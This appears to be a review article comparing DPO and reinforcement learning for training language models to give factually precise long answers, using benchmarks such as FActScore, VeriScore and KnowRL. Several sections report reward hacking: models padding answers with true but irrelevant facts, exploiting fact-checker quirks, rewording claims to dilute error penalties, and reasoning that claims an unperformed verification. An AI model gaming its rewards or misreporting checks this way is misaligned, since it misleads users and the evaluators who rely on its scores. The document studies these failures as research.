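RLFH had the highest average precision, although it answered fewer of the biography prompts. DPO improved biographies by only 1.9 points, far less than in 2023. DoLa did much worse here than in other tests on long answers. Its fall of almost nine points may be due more to the settings Wen and colleagues used than to the method.

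ITI and DPO were almost level, and which one did better depends on how precision is averaged. Wen and colleagues calculated precision for each answer and then took the mean, which put ITI ahead by 0.6 points on biographies. Dividing the average number of correct claims by the average total number of claims instead gives 60% for DPO, 58% for the original model and 54% for ITI. The 0.6-point lead means little in any case, because the checker's average scores differed from human scores by 4 to 10 points when Wen and colleagues validated it.

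RLFH's lead over DPO is larger, but the two methods also used different feedback. DPO used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores for whole answers, while RLFH used the smaller Llama model's judgments of its own statements. The Qwen model also graded the final test, so any bias in the grading should have favoured DPO.

Wen and colleagues then varied how precisely the reward identified errors. With one reward for the whole answer, PPO averaged 64.7% over the three tests, almost the same as DPO's 64.5%. It averaged 66.9% with a reward for each sentence and 68.6% with a reward for each statement. Nearly all of RLFH's advantage over DPO disappeared when the reward didn't identify which parts of an answer were wrong.

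## Does reinforcement learning beat DPO when both use the same fact-checker?

In two experiments that trained both methods on scores from the same fact-checker, reinforcement learning produced more precise answers than DPO, by about two percentage points in one experiment and about five in the other. Reinforcement learning also followed its reward more closely. It gained more than DPO when the reward covered detail or general quality as well as precision, and in one of the experiments it lost more when the reward covered only precision.

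### Why new answers can help or harm

Standard DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of answers. PPO and GRPO are on-policy, so each update uses answers the current model just generated.

Suppose a model writing biographies often gets a scientist's birth year wrong, and DPO trains it on pairs that discourage this. Partway through training, the model stops making that mistake but starts naming the wrong university. If the fixed pairs contain no example of the new error, DPO can't correct it. An on-policy method would send the model's new biographies to the fact-checker and make the wrong university less probable.

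*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how offline training can go wrong. A reference model writes answers A and B half the time each and never writes C. The training data contain a single pair, in which A is preferred to B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the model stops writing B, so a model that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time also minimizes the loss, although nobody has judged C. The RLHF objective rules this out because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer the reference model never gives. In a simulation with eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the training data from 0.11 to 0.23.

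On-policy training also gives the model many chances to exploit mistakes in the checker. Suppose the checker accepts vague claims too readily, and one answer in a hundred is full of them. A fixed dataset will contain only a few such answers. In reinforcement learning, their high scores lead the model to produce more of them in the next batch, and training reinforces them again. DPO also learns from any checker mistakes that affected the ranking of its pairs. Xu and colleagues prove that any solution PPO finds by exploiting a flawed reward model also minimises the DPO loss.

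### DPO and reinforcement learning on other tasks

General comparisons suggest that training on new answers from the updated model often matters more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems and, separately, on general instructions. They varied how often DPO replaced its training answers with new ones.

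| Training | Mathematics problems solved | Win rate on general instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 21.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 38.3% |
| DPO, answers from a model updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 59.4% |
| DPO, answers from the current model | 58.7% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 55.0% |

DPO trained on new answers from the model did about as well as GRPO, and both did much better than offline DPO. The model didn't need to supply new answers at every step. In the experiments on general instructions, on-policy training made answers longer over time because the reward model scored longer answers higher.

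Xu and colleagues found a larger advantage for PPO. On a set of difficult programming problems, PPO raised the share solved from 15.2% to 22.4%, while offline DPO lowered it to zero. Repeating DPO with new answers gave only 3.2%. But PPO's success depended on its settings, so a comparison of two algorithms also reflects how well the researchers tuned each one. On an easier set of problems, a basic version of PPO lowered the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, and three changes, including larger batches, then raised it to 44.4%.

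Neither of these studies measured factual accuracy. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* by including TruthfulQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each algorithm on each of five preference datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across all the skills they tested, but 2.5 points lower on TruthfulQA and about the same on MMLU.

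The result on TruthfulQA varied with the data. PPO scored 8 points lower than DPO on one dataset and 2.2 points higher on another. When Ivison and colleagues used DPO throughout and changed only the dataset, TruthfulQA scores ranged from 54.7% to 69.3%, a much wider spread than the average difference between PPO and DPO. These datasets recorded general preferences rather than fact-checks, and neither test grades a long answer claim by claim.

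### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues compared reinforcement learning and DPO on long factual answers, using VeriScore to supply the training signal for both. Other researchers have since tried to reproduce their reinforcement learning method, which is called FactGRPO in later work.

The first obstacle was speed. VeriScore took about two minutes to check one answer, mainly because it processed sentences and claims one at a time. Chen and colleagues cut the average to less than five seconds by sending all the sentences to the claim extractor together, searching Google for many claims at once and verifying the claims in parallel. Checking 16,000 answers in sequence would take about 22 days at two minutes each, but less than a day at five seconds.

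The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and about 7,000 factual questions written by Llama 4, such as how anti-reflective coatings on lenses work. For 3,000 of the questions, Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten answers each, reasoning before each one. SFT then trained the model on the most precise answer to each question. DPO and GRPO both started from the resulting model and used the remaining 4,000 questions.

If VeriScore finds $T$ claims in an answer and evidence for $S$ of them, the GRPO reward is

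$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

The first term measures precision, the second measures detail, and the third measures relevance. For the third, the original Llama model writes its own answer to the question and judges which of the two is better. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the answer being scored wins and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count, and an answer in the wrong format scores −1.

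Consider a short answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 and a long one with 30 out of 40.

| Reward | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Precision and detail, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Precision and detail, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Precision and relevance, $\mu = 0.1$, if only the long answer beats the original model's | 0.82 | 0.83 |

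With the smaller detail weight, the short answer still scores higher. With the larger one, the long answer wins despite its ten unsupported claims.

Chen and colleagues added 1 to $T$ to avoid dividing by zero, but this also penalises very short answers. An answer with a single correct claim and no others scores 0.50, while one with ten correct claims scores 0.91 and one with fifty scores 0.98. Even the "precision only" reward therefore somewhat favours answers that state more facts.

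### Precise answers and popular answers

Chen and colleagues tested their models on six sets of questions. Two are LongFact and the biography requests from the original FActScore study. FAVA and AlpacaFact contain requests for information, FactBench draws on users' conversations with chatbots, and FACTORY consists of difficult questions that people have verified. The researchers used VeriScore to measure each model's precision and number of supported claims, and GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of the original model.

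In the first test, two reasoning models from early 2025 had lower precision than similar models without reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B averaged 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. QwQ-32B included more supported claims than its counterpart (27.3 compared with 21.9), but DeepSeek-R1 included fewer (27.0 compared with 30.7).

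In GPT-4o's comparisons, the reasoning models' answers still won more often than not, with win rates of 55% for DeepSeek-R1 and 68% for QwQ. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning models lost precision because their training rewarded mathematics and programming rather than facts. They use their own method to test whether a factual reward can help a reasoning model do better.

The table gives averages over the six sets.

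| Llama 3.1 8B | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO (precision and relevance) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO (precision only) | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |

DPO and the main GRPO model were almost equal in precision, and each scored higher on three of the six sets. GRPO had more supported claims and a higher win rate on all six.

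But the main GRPO model received a reward for relevance as well as precision ($\lambda = 0$, $\mu = 0.1$), while Chen and colleagues ranked the DPO pairs by precision alone. GRPO trained on precision alone is a closer match, and it led DPO by 1.9 points in precision, 4.3 supported claims and 5.7 points in win rate. The main model led DPO by 16.6 points in win rate, and about two thirds of that lead appeared only with the relevance reward. Ranking the DPO pairs by both precision and relevance would show how much of that improvement needs reinforcement learning.

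Even the closer match leaves several differences between the methods.

| | DPO | GRPO (precision only) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that VeriScore scored | about 40,000 | about 16,000 |
| Answers used to train the model | about 7,400, fixed in advance | about 16,000, written during training |
| Limit on length | the two answers in a pair differ by at most 10% | no such limit |
| Processors (H100) | 16 | 40, plus 32 for the checker |

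The first two rows are calculated from the number of questions and the number of answers per question. DPO had more answers to choose from than GRPO but trained on fewer. Its answers came from a prompt with two worked examples, while GRPO's came from the model being trained.

The length limit kept DPO from simply learning to write less, but it may also have given DPO less opportunity to learn that longer answers can contain more correct facts. Any of these differences could explain part of GRPO's small lead of 1.9 points, and Chen and colleagues report no confidence intervals to show whether that lead is more than chance. In their earlier experiment, Wen and colleagues also found almost no difference between PPO and DPO when PPO received one score for the whole answer.

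An experiment like the one by Lanchantin and colleagues, with VeriScore as the reward, would separate the effect of new answers from the effect of the algorithm. One model would train with DPO on fixed pairs of answers, and another would train with DPO on new pairs that it generates during training. If the second model matched one trained with GRPO, most of GRPO's advantage would come from the new answers.

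### How models exploited the reward

Chen and colleagues added the relevance term because some answers scored well without addressing the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

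More examples of this behaviour appeared when they changed the weights.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Precision, relevance, detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
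| Precision, relevance, detail ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model in the third row is the best by VeriScore's measures alone, with the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims. But GPT-4o gave it the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues read its answers and found that it had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

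Adding the relevance reward to the precision and detail rewards raised the win rate from 36.9% to 51.8%, but lowered precision by more than seven points. Some of the earlier precision had evidently come from easy, marginal facts. The larger detail weight raised the number of supported claims to 44.2, but the win rate fell below 50% again.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns in its introduction that rewarding factuality alone makes answers much shorter and less detailed. In the table, however, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The extra 1 in the reward's denominator may be one reason, since it lowers the reward for the shortest answers.

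In one published example, the main GRPO model left out some of the details that the original Llama model had invented. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model made up a founder, a founding date and an annual number of emergency visits. It also falsely described the philosopher W. V. Quine as a psychiatrist who had worked there. The trained model correctly dated the hospital to 1736, gave its address, and described the emergency department as one of the busiest in the city without adding a figure.

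The model's reasoning before this answer includes a claim that the address was verified, although the model had no search engine to check it with. Such statements are part of the text that training encouraged and don't show that any check took place. When Llama 3.1 70B classified the reasoning, it most often found strategies such as synthesis, summary and explanation, rather than the calculation and backtracking common in mathematics.

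### The missing human check

No human checked the answers from any of these models. Chen and colleagues give the cost of human fact-checking as the reason, and they acknowledge that their model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks.

They tried to limit this problem by using different models for training and testing. Llama 3.3 70B extracted and judged claims during training, while VeriScore's original, specially trained models did this in the final test. The original 8B Llama model judged relevance during training, and GPT-4o judged it in the test. The gains therefore don't depend on how one model judges.

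But the training and test versions of VeriScore follow the same procedure, and both count a claim as unsupported if the search results are inconclusive. A model could therefore raise its precision in both training and testing by stating facts that are easy to confirm by search, such as a hospital's address, instead of equally true facts that are harder to find. GPT-4o's win rates might not reveal this, because they measure how well an answer follows the instruction.

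### KLCF: rewarding facts the model already knows

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests DPO and GRPO with two factual signals, so both the algorithms and the signals can be compared. The paper's own method, KLCF, aims to make a model state more of what it knows and leave out what it doesn't.

KLCF does most of its fact-checking before reinforcement learning begins:

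1. The pre-trained model writes eight answers to each question.
2. A smaller model extracts the claims, and a checker compares them with Wikipedia.
3. The supported claims, without duplicates and unimportant details, form a checklist for the question. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the average checklist has 11 items.
4. Claims that Wikipedia supports or contradicts train a truthfulness model, which learns to score a new claim without looking it up.

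During reinforcement learning, a verifier compares each answer with its checklist. If the answer agrees with 6 of 11 items, contradicts 2 and omits 3, its recall is 6/11 and its precision on the checklist is 6/8. The truthfulness model scores all the claims in the answer, including those outside the checklist, and KLCF takes the average. With an average of 0.8 and the weights that worked best in training from the pre-trained model, the factual reward is

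$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{6}{11} + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{6}{8} + \tfrac12\cdot 0.8 = 0.72$$

The checklist encourages the model to include facts it might otherwise leave out, and the truthfulness score discourages it from adding doubtful ones. KLCF also adds a small reward for general quality and penalties for answers over about 850 tokens and for the wrong format.

Because the method needs no searches during training, each step took 212 seconds, compared with 1,141 seconds when FActScore supplied the reward. Preparing the checklists and scoring models took about 20 hours, but later training runs can reuse them. The faster scoring is somewhat less accurate. The 14B truthfulness model correctly classified 83% of claims in a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims.

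### DPO and GRPO with two different signals

Li and colleagues ran DPO and GRPO from the same starting point, a 14B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. For DPO, they scored eight answers to each question and paired the best with the worst. The first results column gives FActScore on biographies. Precision and recall are simple averages over three other benchmarks, LongWiki, LongFact and FACTORY. The win rate is against the starting model, averaged over LongFact and FACTORY.

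| Training | FActScore | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.7% | 52.6% | 34.8% | – |
| DPO, FActScore | 53.0% | 53.7% | 35.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO, FActScore | 57.6% | 59.3% | 34.0% | 29.9% |
| DPO, KLCF's factual rewards | 54.9% | 55.8% | 36.5% | 54.7% |
| GRPO, full KLCF reward | 55.7% | 58.8% | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| GRPO, FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 56.2% | 49.4% | 65.9% |

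With FActScore as the signal, GRPO was 4.6 points more accurate than DPO on biographies and 5.6 points more precise on the other benchmarks. But its win rate was 16 points lower, even though recall fell only slightly. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by contrast, GRPO rewarded only for precision had a higher win rate than DPO. The two experiments used different models, judges and opponents, so they don't establish which algorithm produces more helpful answers when the reward covers only precision.

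With KLCF's rewards, GRPO led DPO by 0.8 points on biographies. On the other benchmarks, it led by 3 points in precision and 15 in recall. But Li and colleagues describe scoring the DPO pairs only for checklist recall, checklist precision and truthfulness, while GRPO's reward also included general quality and a length penalty, so the algorithm was again not the only difference. The reward for general quality might explain some of the extra recall, but the length penalty can't, because it only discourages long answers.

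Switching from FActScore to KLCF's rewards helped GRPO much more than DPO, raising GRPO's win rate by 43 points and DPO's by 9. This may be because DPO learns only from answers written before training, while GRPO can build on improvements as the model makes them. The same process could also strengthen an unwanted habit, as in the answer about Leon Wildes.

In the last row of the table, adding the number of claims to the FActScore reward, without a checklist, raised GRPO's recall from 34.0% to 49.4% and its win rate from 29.9% to 65.9%. Full KLCF led this simpler version by only 1.8 points on biographies, 2.6 in precision and 2.3 in recall, and on FACTORY its F1 score was slightly lower. KLCF's clearest advantage over the simpler version is that its reward takes less computation.

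In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues applied GRPO directly to the pre-trained model. The model's FActScore on biographies was 46.8% before training, 54.8% with FActScore as the reward and 61.2% with KLCF. When they used only the truthfulness part of KLCF's factual reward, FActScore rose to 69.6%, but recall on LongWiki fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. With only the checklist part, FActScore was 48.8% and LongWiki recall was 67.8%. Every run used GRPO, so the choice of reward could change FActScore by more than 20 points.

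All of these results come from automatic graders. In the FActScore tests, the grader used the same Wikipedia index that Li and colleagues used to prepare the training data, so a model trained to state facts found in that index has an advantage on those tests.

### Newer rewards for long answers

Several papers from 2026 compare or redesign the reward within reinforcement learning. *Only Say What You Know* uses two versions of GRPO as baselines, one with Chen and colleagues' VeriScore reward and one with a yes-or-no reward based on retrieved evidence. *From Refuse to Richness* takes Chen and colleagues' method as its closest baseline. Its reward uses a rubric for each question that lists the information a good answer should cover. The rubric resembles KLCF's checklist but comes from the question and, where available, a reference document, rather than from the model's own answers.

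*Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, warns that a penalty based on the share of false claims is vulnerable to reward hacking in long answers. For example, if 2 of 10 claims are false, the penalty is 0.2. If the model adds ten rewordings of its eight true claims, 2 of 20 claims are false and the penalty falls to 0.1, although the reader has learned nothing new. To prevent this, Baichuan-M3's reward groups similar claims and scores one from each group, with more weight on claims central to the answer. The precision term in the VeriScore reward has the same weakness unless the checker removes repeated claims.

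## Are the models more accurate only because they say less?

Saying less accounts for most of the gain in some experiments and none of it in others. Models trained with DPO on fact-checked pairs or GRPO with the VeriScore reward made more correct claims per answer, and a larger share of their claims were correct. Other training has mainly led models to leave claims out or decline questions, and how much that helps a reader depends on which claims are left out.

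### Three ways to raise precision

A model can raise its precision by recalling more facts correctly, by dropping doubtful claims, or by cutting answers short and refusing some requests. Suppose a user asks for biographies of a famous person and an obscure one. In the invented numbers below, each change raises average precision from 60% to 80%.

| | Famous: correct / total | Obscure: correct / total | Precision | Detail level (average) | False claims (average) | Correct claims lost per false claim removed |
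|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24 / 30 | 12 / 30 | 60% | 18 | 12 | – |
| Recalls more facts | 24 / 30 | 24 / 30 | 80% | 24 | 6 | none lost |
| Drops doubtful claims | 24 / 30 | 8 / 10 | 80% | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Stops after ten claims | 9 / 10 | 7 / 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Refuses the obscure person | 24 / 30 | refusal | 80% | 12 | 3 | 0.67 |

Precision is the same in the last four rows because FActScore leaves refusals out of its average. The last column shows how well the model chose which claims to remove. Deleting claims at random would remove 1.5 correct claims for each false one, the original ratio of 18 to 12, and would leave overall precision unchanged on average.

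A higher detail level doesn't prove better recall, because a model can add easy but irrelevant facts. The GRPO models that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained sometimes did this.

### Why exam-style scoring rewards guessing

Better recall isn't possible for every fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show mathematically that pre-training leads to errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", so they ask why later training doesn't teach it to.

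Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

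They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$, which is the same threshold rule as in Schulman's proposed reward. The penalty is 9 points at $t = 0.9$ and 3 at $t = 0.75$. (The paper lists 2 for the latter, but its own formula gives 3.) They want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because adding a few hallucination tests would have little effect while many other benchmarks reward guessing. They argue from incentives and don't train a model under the new scores to test the proposal.

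### Do long answers have the same problem?

For open-ended requests such as biographies, Kalai and colleagues suggest treating any response that contains a falsehood as an error, though they add that it would be natural to count the errors. The usual measures of long answers do count them, which gives models different incentives from those of an exam. Suppose a model has made ten claims, nine of them correct, and could add an eleventh.

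| Measure | Chance of being right at which the extra claim pays |
|---|---|
| Detail level | any chance above 0 |
| F1@26 | above 25% |
| Precision | above 90% |

When the number of supported claims $S$ is below the target $K$, F1@K simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$, where $T$ is the total number of claims. An extra claim therefore raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is above $S/(T+K)$, which here is 9/36, or 25%.

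Detail level therefore rewards guessing, as exams do, and F1@K rewards it less strongly. Precision has the opposite fault, because it discourages a claim that is 85% likely to be true. The argument that exams reward guessing applies to long answers only when the score gives enough credit for completeness, as many general quality ratings do.

### One point for an answer without contradictions

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward stricter than precision. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved evidence, and 0 otherwise. (They are a different group from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, who used VeriScore.)

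The training requests came from real chatbot conversations. Before training, the researchers saved up to ten web pages for each request. During training, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages from those pages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares them with the whole answer. Training runs two to four times faster than with VeriScore because Qwen3-32B doesn't split the answer into claims. Omissions don't count as errors, nor do claims that the passages don't mention, and an answer that admits ignorance gets the full point.

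With this reward alone, the safest answer is a very short one. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 60% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21%. The KL penalty counteracts this incentive to write less. All error-free answers, including refusals, have the same reward, so in the ideal solution a model that originally gave a detailed correct answer twice as often as a refusal would keep that ratio.

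Actual training can depart from this ideal. When Chen, Asai and colleagues varied the penalty, a coefficient of 0.001 made answers too short and less useful, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. They used 0.001 for their main 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the 4-billion-parameter one, so the right setting may depend on the model.

### Results against SFT, DPO and other rewards

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The first two columns show the share of claims that the evidence did not support, for biographies and for WildHallucinations, a set of questions on many subjects. The next two show the share of wrong answers to short questions when the model was allowed to say "I don't know". These questions come from PopQA, which covers facts about people and things of varying popularity, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science.

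| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval win rate | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7% | 61.6 |
| SFT on the most factual answers | 75.3% | 46.5% | 70.4% | 50.0% | 55.7% | 61.2 |
| DPO, VeriScore pairs | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0% | 61.2 |
| GRPO, general quality rating | 80.4% | 50.3% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 55.0% | 60.6 |
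| GRPO, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2% | 59.6 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9% | 62.2 |

The binary reward gave the lowest error rate on all four factual tests and left general ability almost unchanged. The paper's abstract reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers on PopQA and GPQA, but these figures are percentage points. The 4-billion-parameter model improved similarly, with its error rate on biographies falling from 81.9% to 46.5%.

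On WildHallucinations, though, the binary reward scored only 0.3 points higher than VeriScore. Its clearest advantage on long answers is that it did not harm their general quality, while VeriScore cut the AlpacaEval win rate by 12.5 points. That comparison may be unfair to VeriScore. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps to limit the harm, while most runs lasted 2,000, and they don't mention the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had added to prevent this kind of harm.

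With VeriScore as the checker for both, GRPO made far fewer errors than DPO but did much worse on AlpacaEval. The more accurate model was therefore again the one optimized further for its reward, including in ways that a judge rated lower.

Training on the general quality rating raised the error rate for biographies by 4.2 points, which supports the concern about guessing in long answers. In one published example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

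Three variants help to explain why the binary reward worked. One turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no score, which lowered general quality. Another penalised only contradicted claims, which also lowered general quality because it encouraged true but less relevant statements. The third had the same verifier rate the whole answer from 0 to 10, and the model learned to exploit the verifier's preference for certain styles. Neither a yes-or-no score nor a check on the whole answer was enough on its own.

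### What the model left out

After training with the binary reward, biographies had 13.6 claims on average instead of 30.0. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while false claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. The biographies lost about 0.01 correct claims for each false one removed, whereas deleting claims at random would have removed about 0.4. These are net changes, so the model may have dropped some correct claims and added easier ones.

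The shorter answers won about as often on AlpacaEval as the earlier, longer ones had. The win rate, without correction for length, fell from 59.4% to 59.3%.

On short questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. The published rates imply that the share of all questions answered correctly fell from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from 49% to 44% on GPQA. The model lost a few correct answers but avoided many more wrong ones. When Chen, Asai and colleagues required an answer to every question, training made little difference to accuracy, which rose only from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. The improvement on these questions therefore came from withholding answers, not from learning to recall more facts.

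### KnowRL: a reward for abstaining

The binary reward gives an abstention the same score as a correct answer. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) instead gave +2 for a correct answer, +1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Under these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 2/3.

KnowRL adds two rewards. The first is +1 if the output follows the required format and −1 if it doesn't. The second is the share of claims in the model's reasoning that a checker can support from a knowledge base, so a correct final answer gets a higher reward if the steps before it are also true. GRPO then trains the model on the total reward.

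The main results come from 300 questions each from SimpleQA and its Chinese counterpart, which ask for short facts. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The percentages of correct answers are calculated from the published rates for the other two outcomes.

| | SimpleQA: correct / wrong / declined | Chinese SimpleQA: correct / wrong / declined |
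|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.7% / 78.0% / 20.3% | 6.0% / 68.3% / 25.7% |
| KnowRL | 1.7% / 57.7% / 40.7% | 6.7% / 58.3% / 35.0% |
| KnowRL with −1 for abstaining | 1.0% / 78.7% / 20.3% | 7.0% / 84.3% / 8.7% |

On SimpleQA, KnowRL replaced wrong answers with refusals, and the model got about five questions right both before and after. The last row directly tests the argument about exam scoring. When abstaining was penalized as much as a wrong answer, the model went back to guessing, much as Llama 2 did in Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment. Ren and colleagues report that refusals rose at first even in this version, then fell as the model learned that guessing earned more reward.

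The check on the reasoning seems to have mattered less than the reward for the final answer. Without the check, the model gave wrong answers to 60.7% of SimpleQA questions, close to the full method's 57.7%. On the Chinese questions, it gave wrong answers to 41.0%, compared with 58.3% for the full method.

Models trained with KnowRL also don't consistently refuse the right questions. Accuracy on attempted questions rose slightly for both models on both tests in the main results, but it fell in three of the four cases when Ren and colleagues sampled five answers to each question. For Skywork-OR1-7B on the Chinese questions, refusals rose from 35.0% to 68.3% while accuracy on attempted questions fell from 11.0% to 10.3%, about what refusing at random would have produced.

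*KARL* (2026) describes a more extreme failure, in which models given a fixed reward for abstaining can quickly learn to abstain on every question. The rewards are then identical, which gives GRPO no training signal, so the model can't recover. KARL avoids this by training in two stages, exploring what the model knows before adjusting when it abstains.

These experiments use short questions, which a model must either answer or decline. A model's refusal rate on SimpleQA is therefore weak evidence of how well it will choose which claims to leave out of a biography.

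### Stating confidence instead of leaving claims out

When a model leaves out claims it is unsure of, the reader may lose a useful guess. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to include such claims and state how likely they are to be true. A medical model that is unsure of a diagnosis could give one condition a 60% chance and name the alternatives, which would help a doctor more than a confident error or silence.

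Training has two stages. First, Llama 2 7B writes several paragraphs on a topic, and a stronger model summarises them, stating its confidence in each claim based on how often the claim appears. SFT on these summaries teaches Llama to write the same way. Reinforcement learning then rewards text that helps a reader answer a related question. A simulated reader uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer.

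This reward favours honest confidence. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model's preferred one is right 75% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 75% | −0.29 | −1.39 | −0.56 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.16 |

Overstating confidence gains little when the answer is right and loses a lot when it is wrong, so stating 75% gives the best average.

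Band and colleagues compared this model with one trained by reinforcement learning for correctness alone on the same trivia data. For both human and simulated readers, confidence matched accuracy much better with the new model, and accuracy was as high or higher. The readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the test measured only what they got from the text.

The model also did better on biographies of 500 people, a task it had not been trained on. Its paragraph on the racing-car designer Rory Byrne gives 75% confidence that he was a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and 50% that he designed cars for teams such as Williams, Benetton and Lotus. But some of the gain in accuracy came from vaguer claims. Band and colleagues give this as the reason their SFT version was more accurate on biographies than the model trained for correctness. Stating confidence can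 therefore reduce detail too, even when the answer stays long.

Good calibration also doesn't make a model accurate. The Llama model's stated confidence was about as reliable as that of versions of GPT-4, although GPT-4 was far more accurate. And percentages throughout a biography can be tiresome to read. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday.

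The more recent *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) combines stated confidence with omission. Its method, CURE, trains a model to write separate claims with a confidence for each, matches those confidences to how often the claims are correct, and uses them to choose which claims to include in its answer. LoVeC, which *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) lists as a paper at a July 2026 computational linguistics conference, uses reinforcement learning to improve stated confidence in long answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also trains models to express their uncertainty faithfully.

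### When is a shorter answer better?

For a reader who can't check claims, leaving out doubtful ones is usually an improvement. A patient reading about a drug may act on a false dose, and a few extra facts don't make up for that. For these readers, the biographies written by the model trained with the binary reward are much better than the original model's, since they have 16 fewer false claims and almost as many correct ones. They are still far from safe to rely on, because more than a third of the remaining claims are false or unsupported.

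A reader who needs coverage may see the same change as a loss. A historian looking for leads can check ten uncertain claims and discard the wrong ones, but can't check a claim that the model left out. Omission can also mislead the patient, who may conclude that a drug doesn't cause a side effect when the model left it out because it was only 60% sure. A reader who sees "I don't know" at least learns that something is missing, but a biography without a birth year looks complete to someone who wasn't looking for it.

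The choice between precision and coverage remains even if a model's confidence is perfectly accurate. Suppose a model could make 30 claims about a scientist, ten at 95% confidence, ten at 70% and ten at 30%.

| Claims included | Expected correct claims | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 19.5 | 65% |
| The 20 at 70% or above | 16.5 | 83% |
| The 10 at 95% | 9.5 | 95% |

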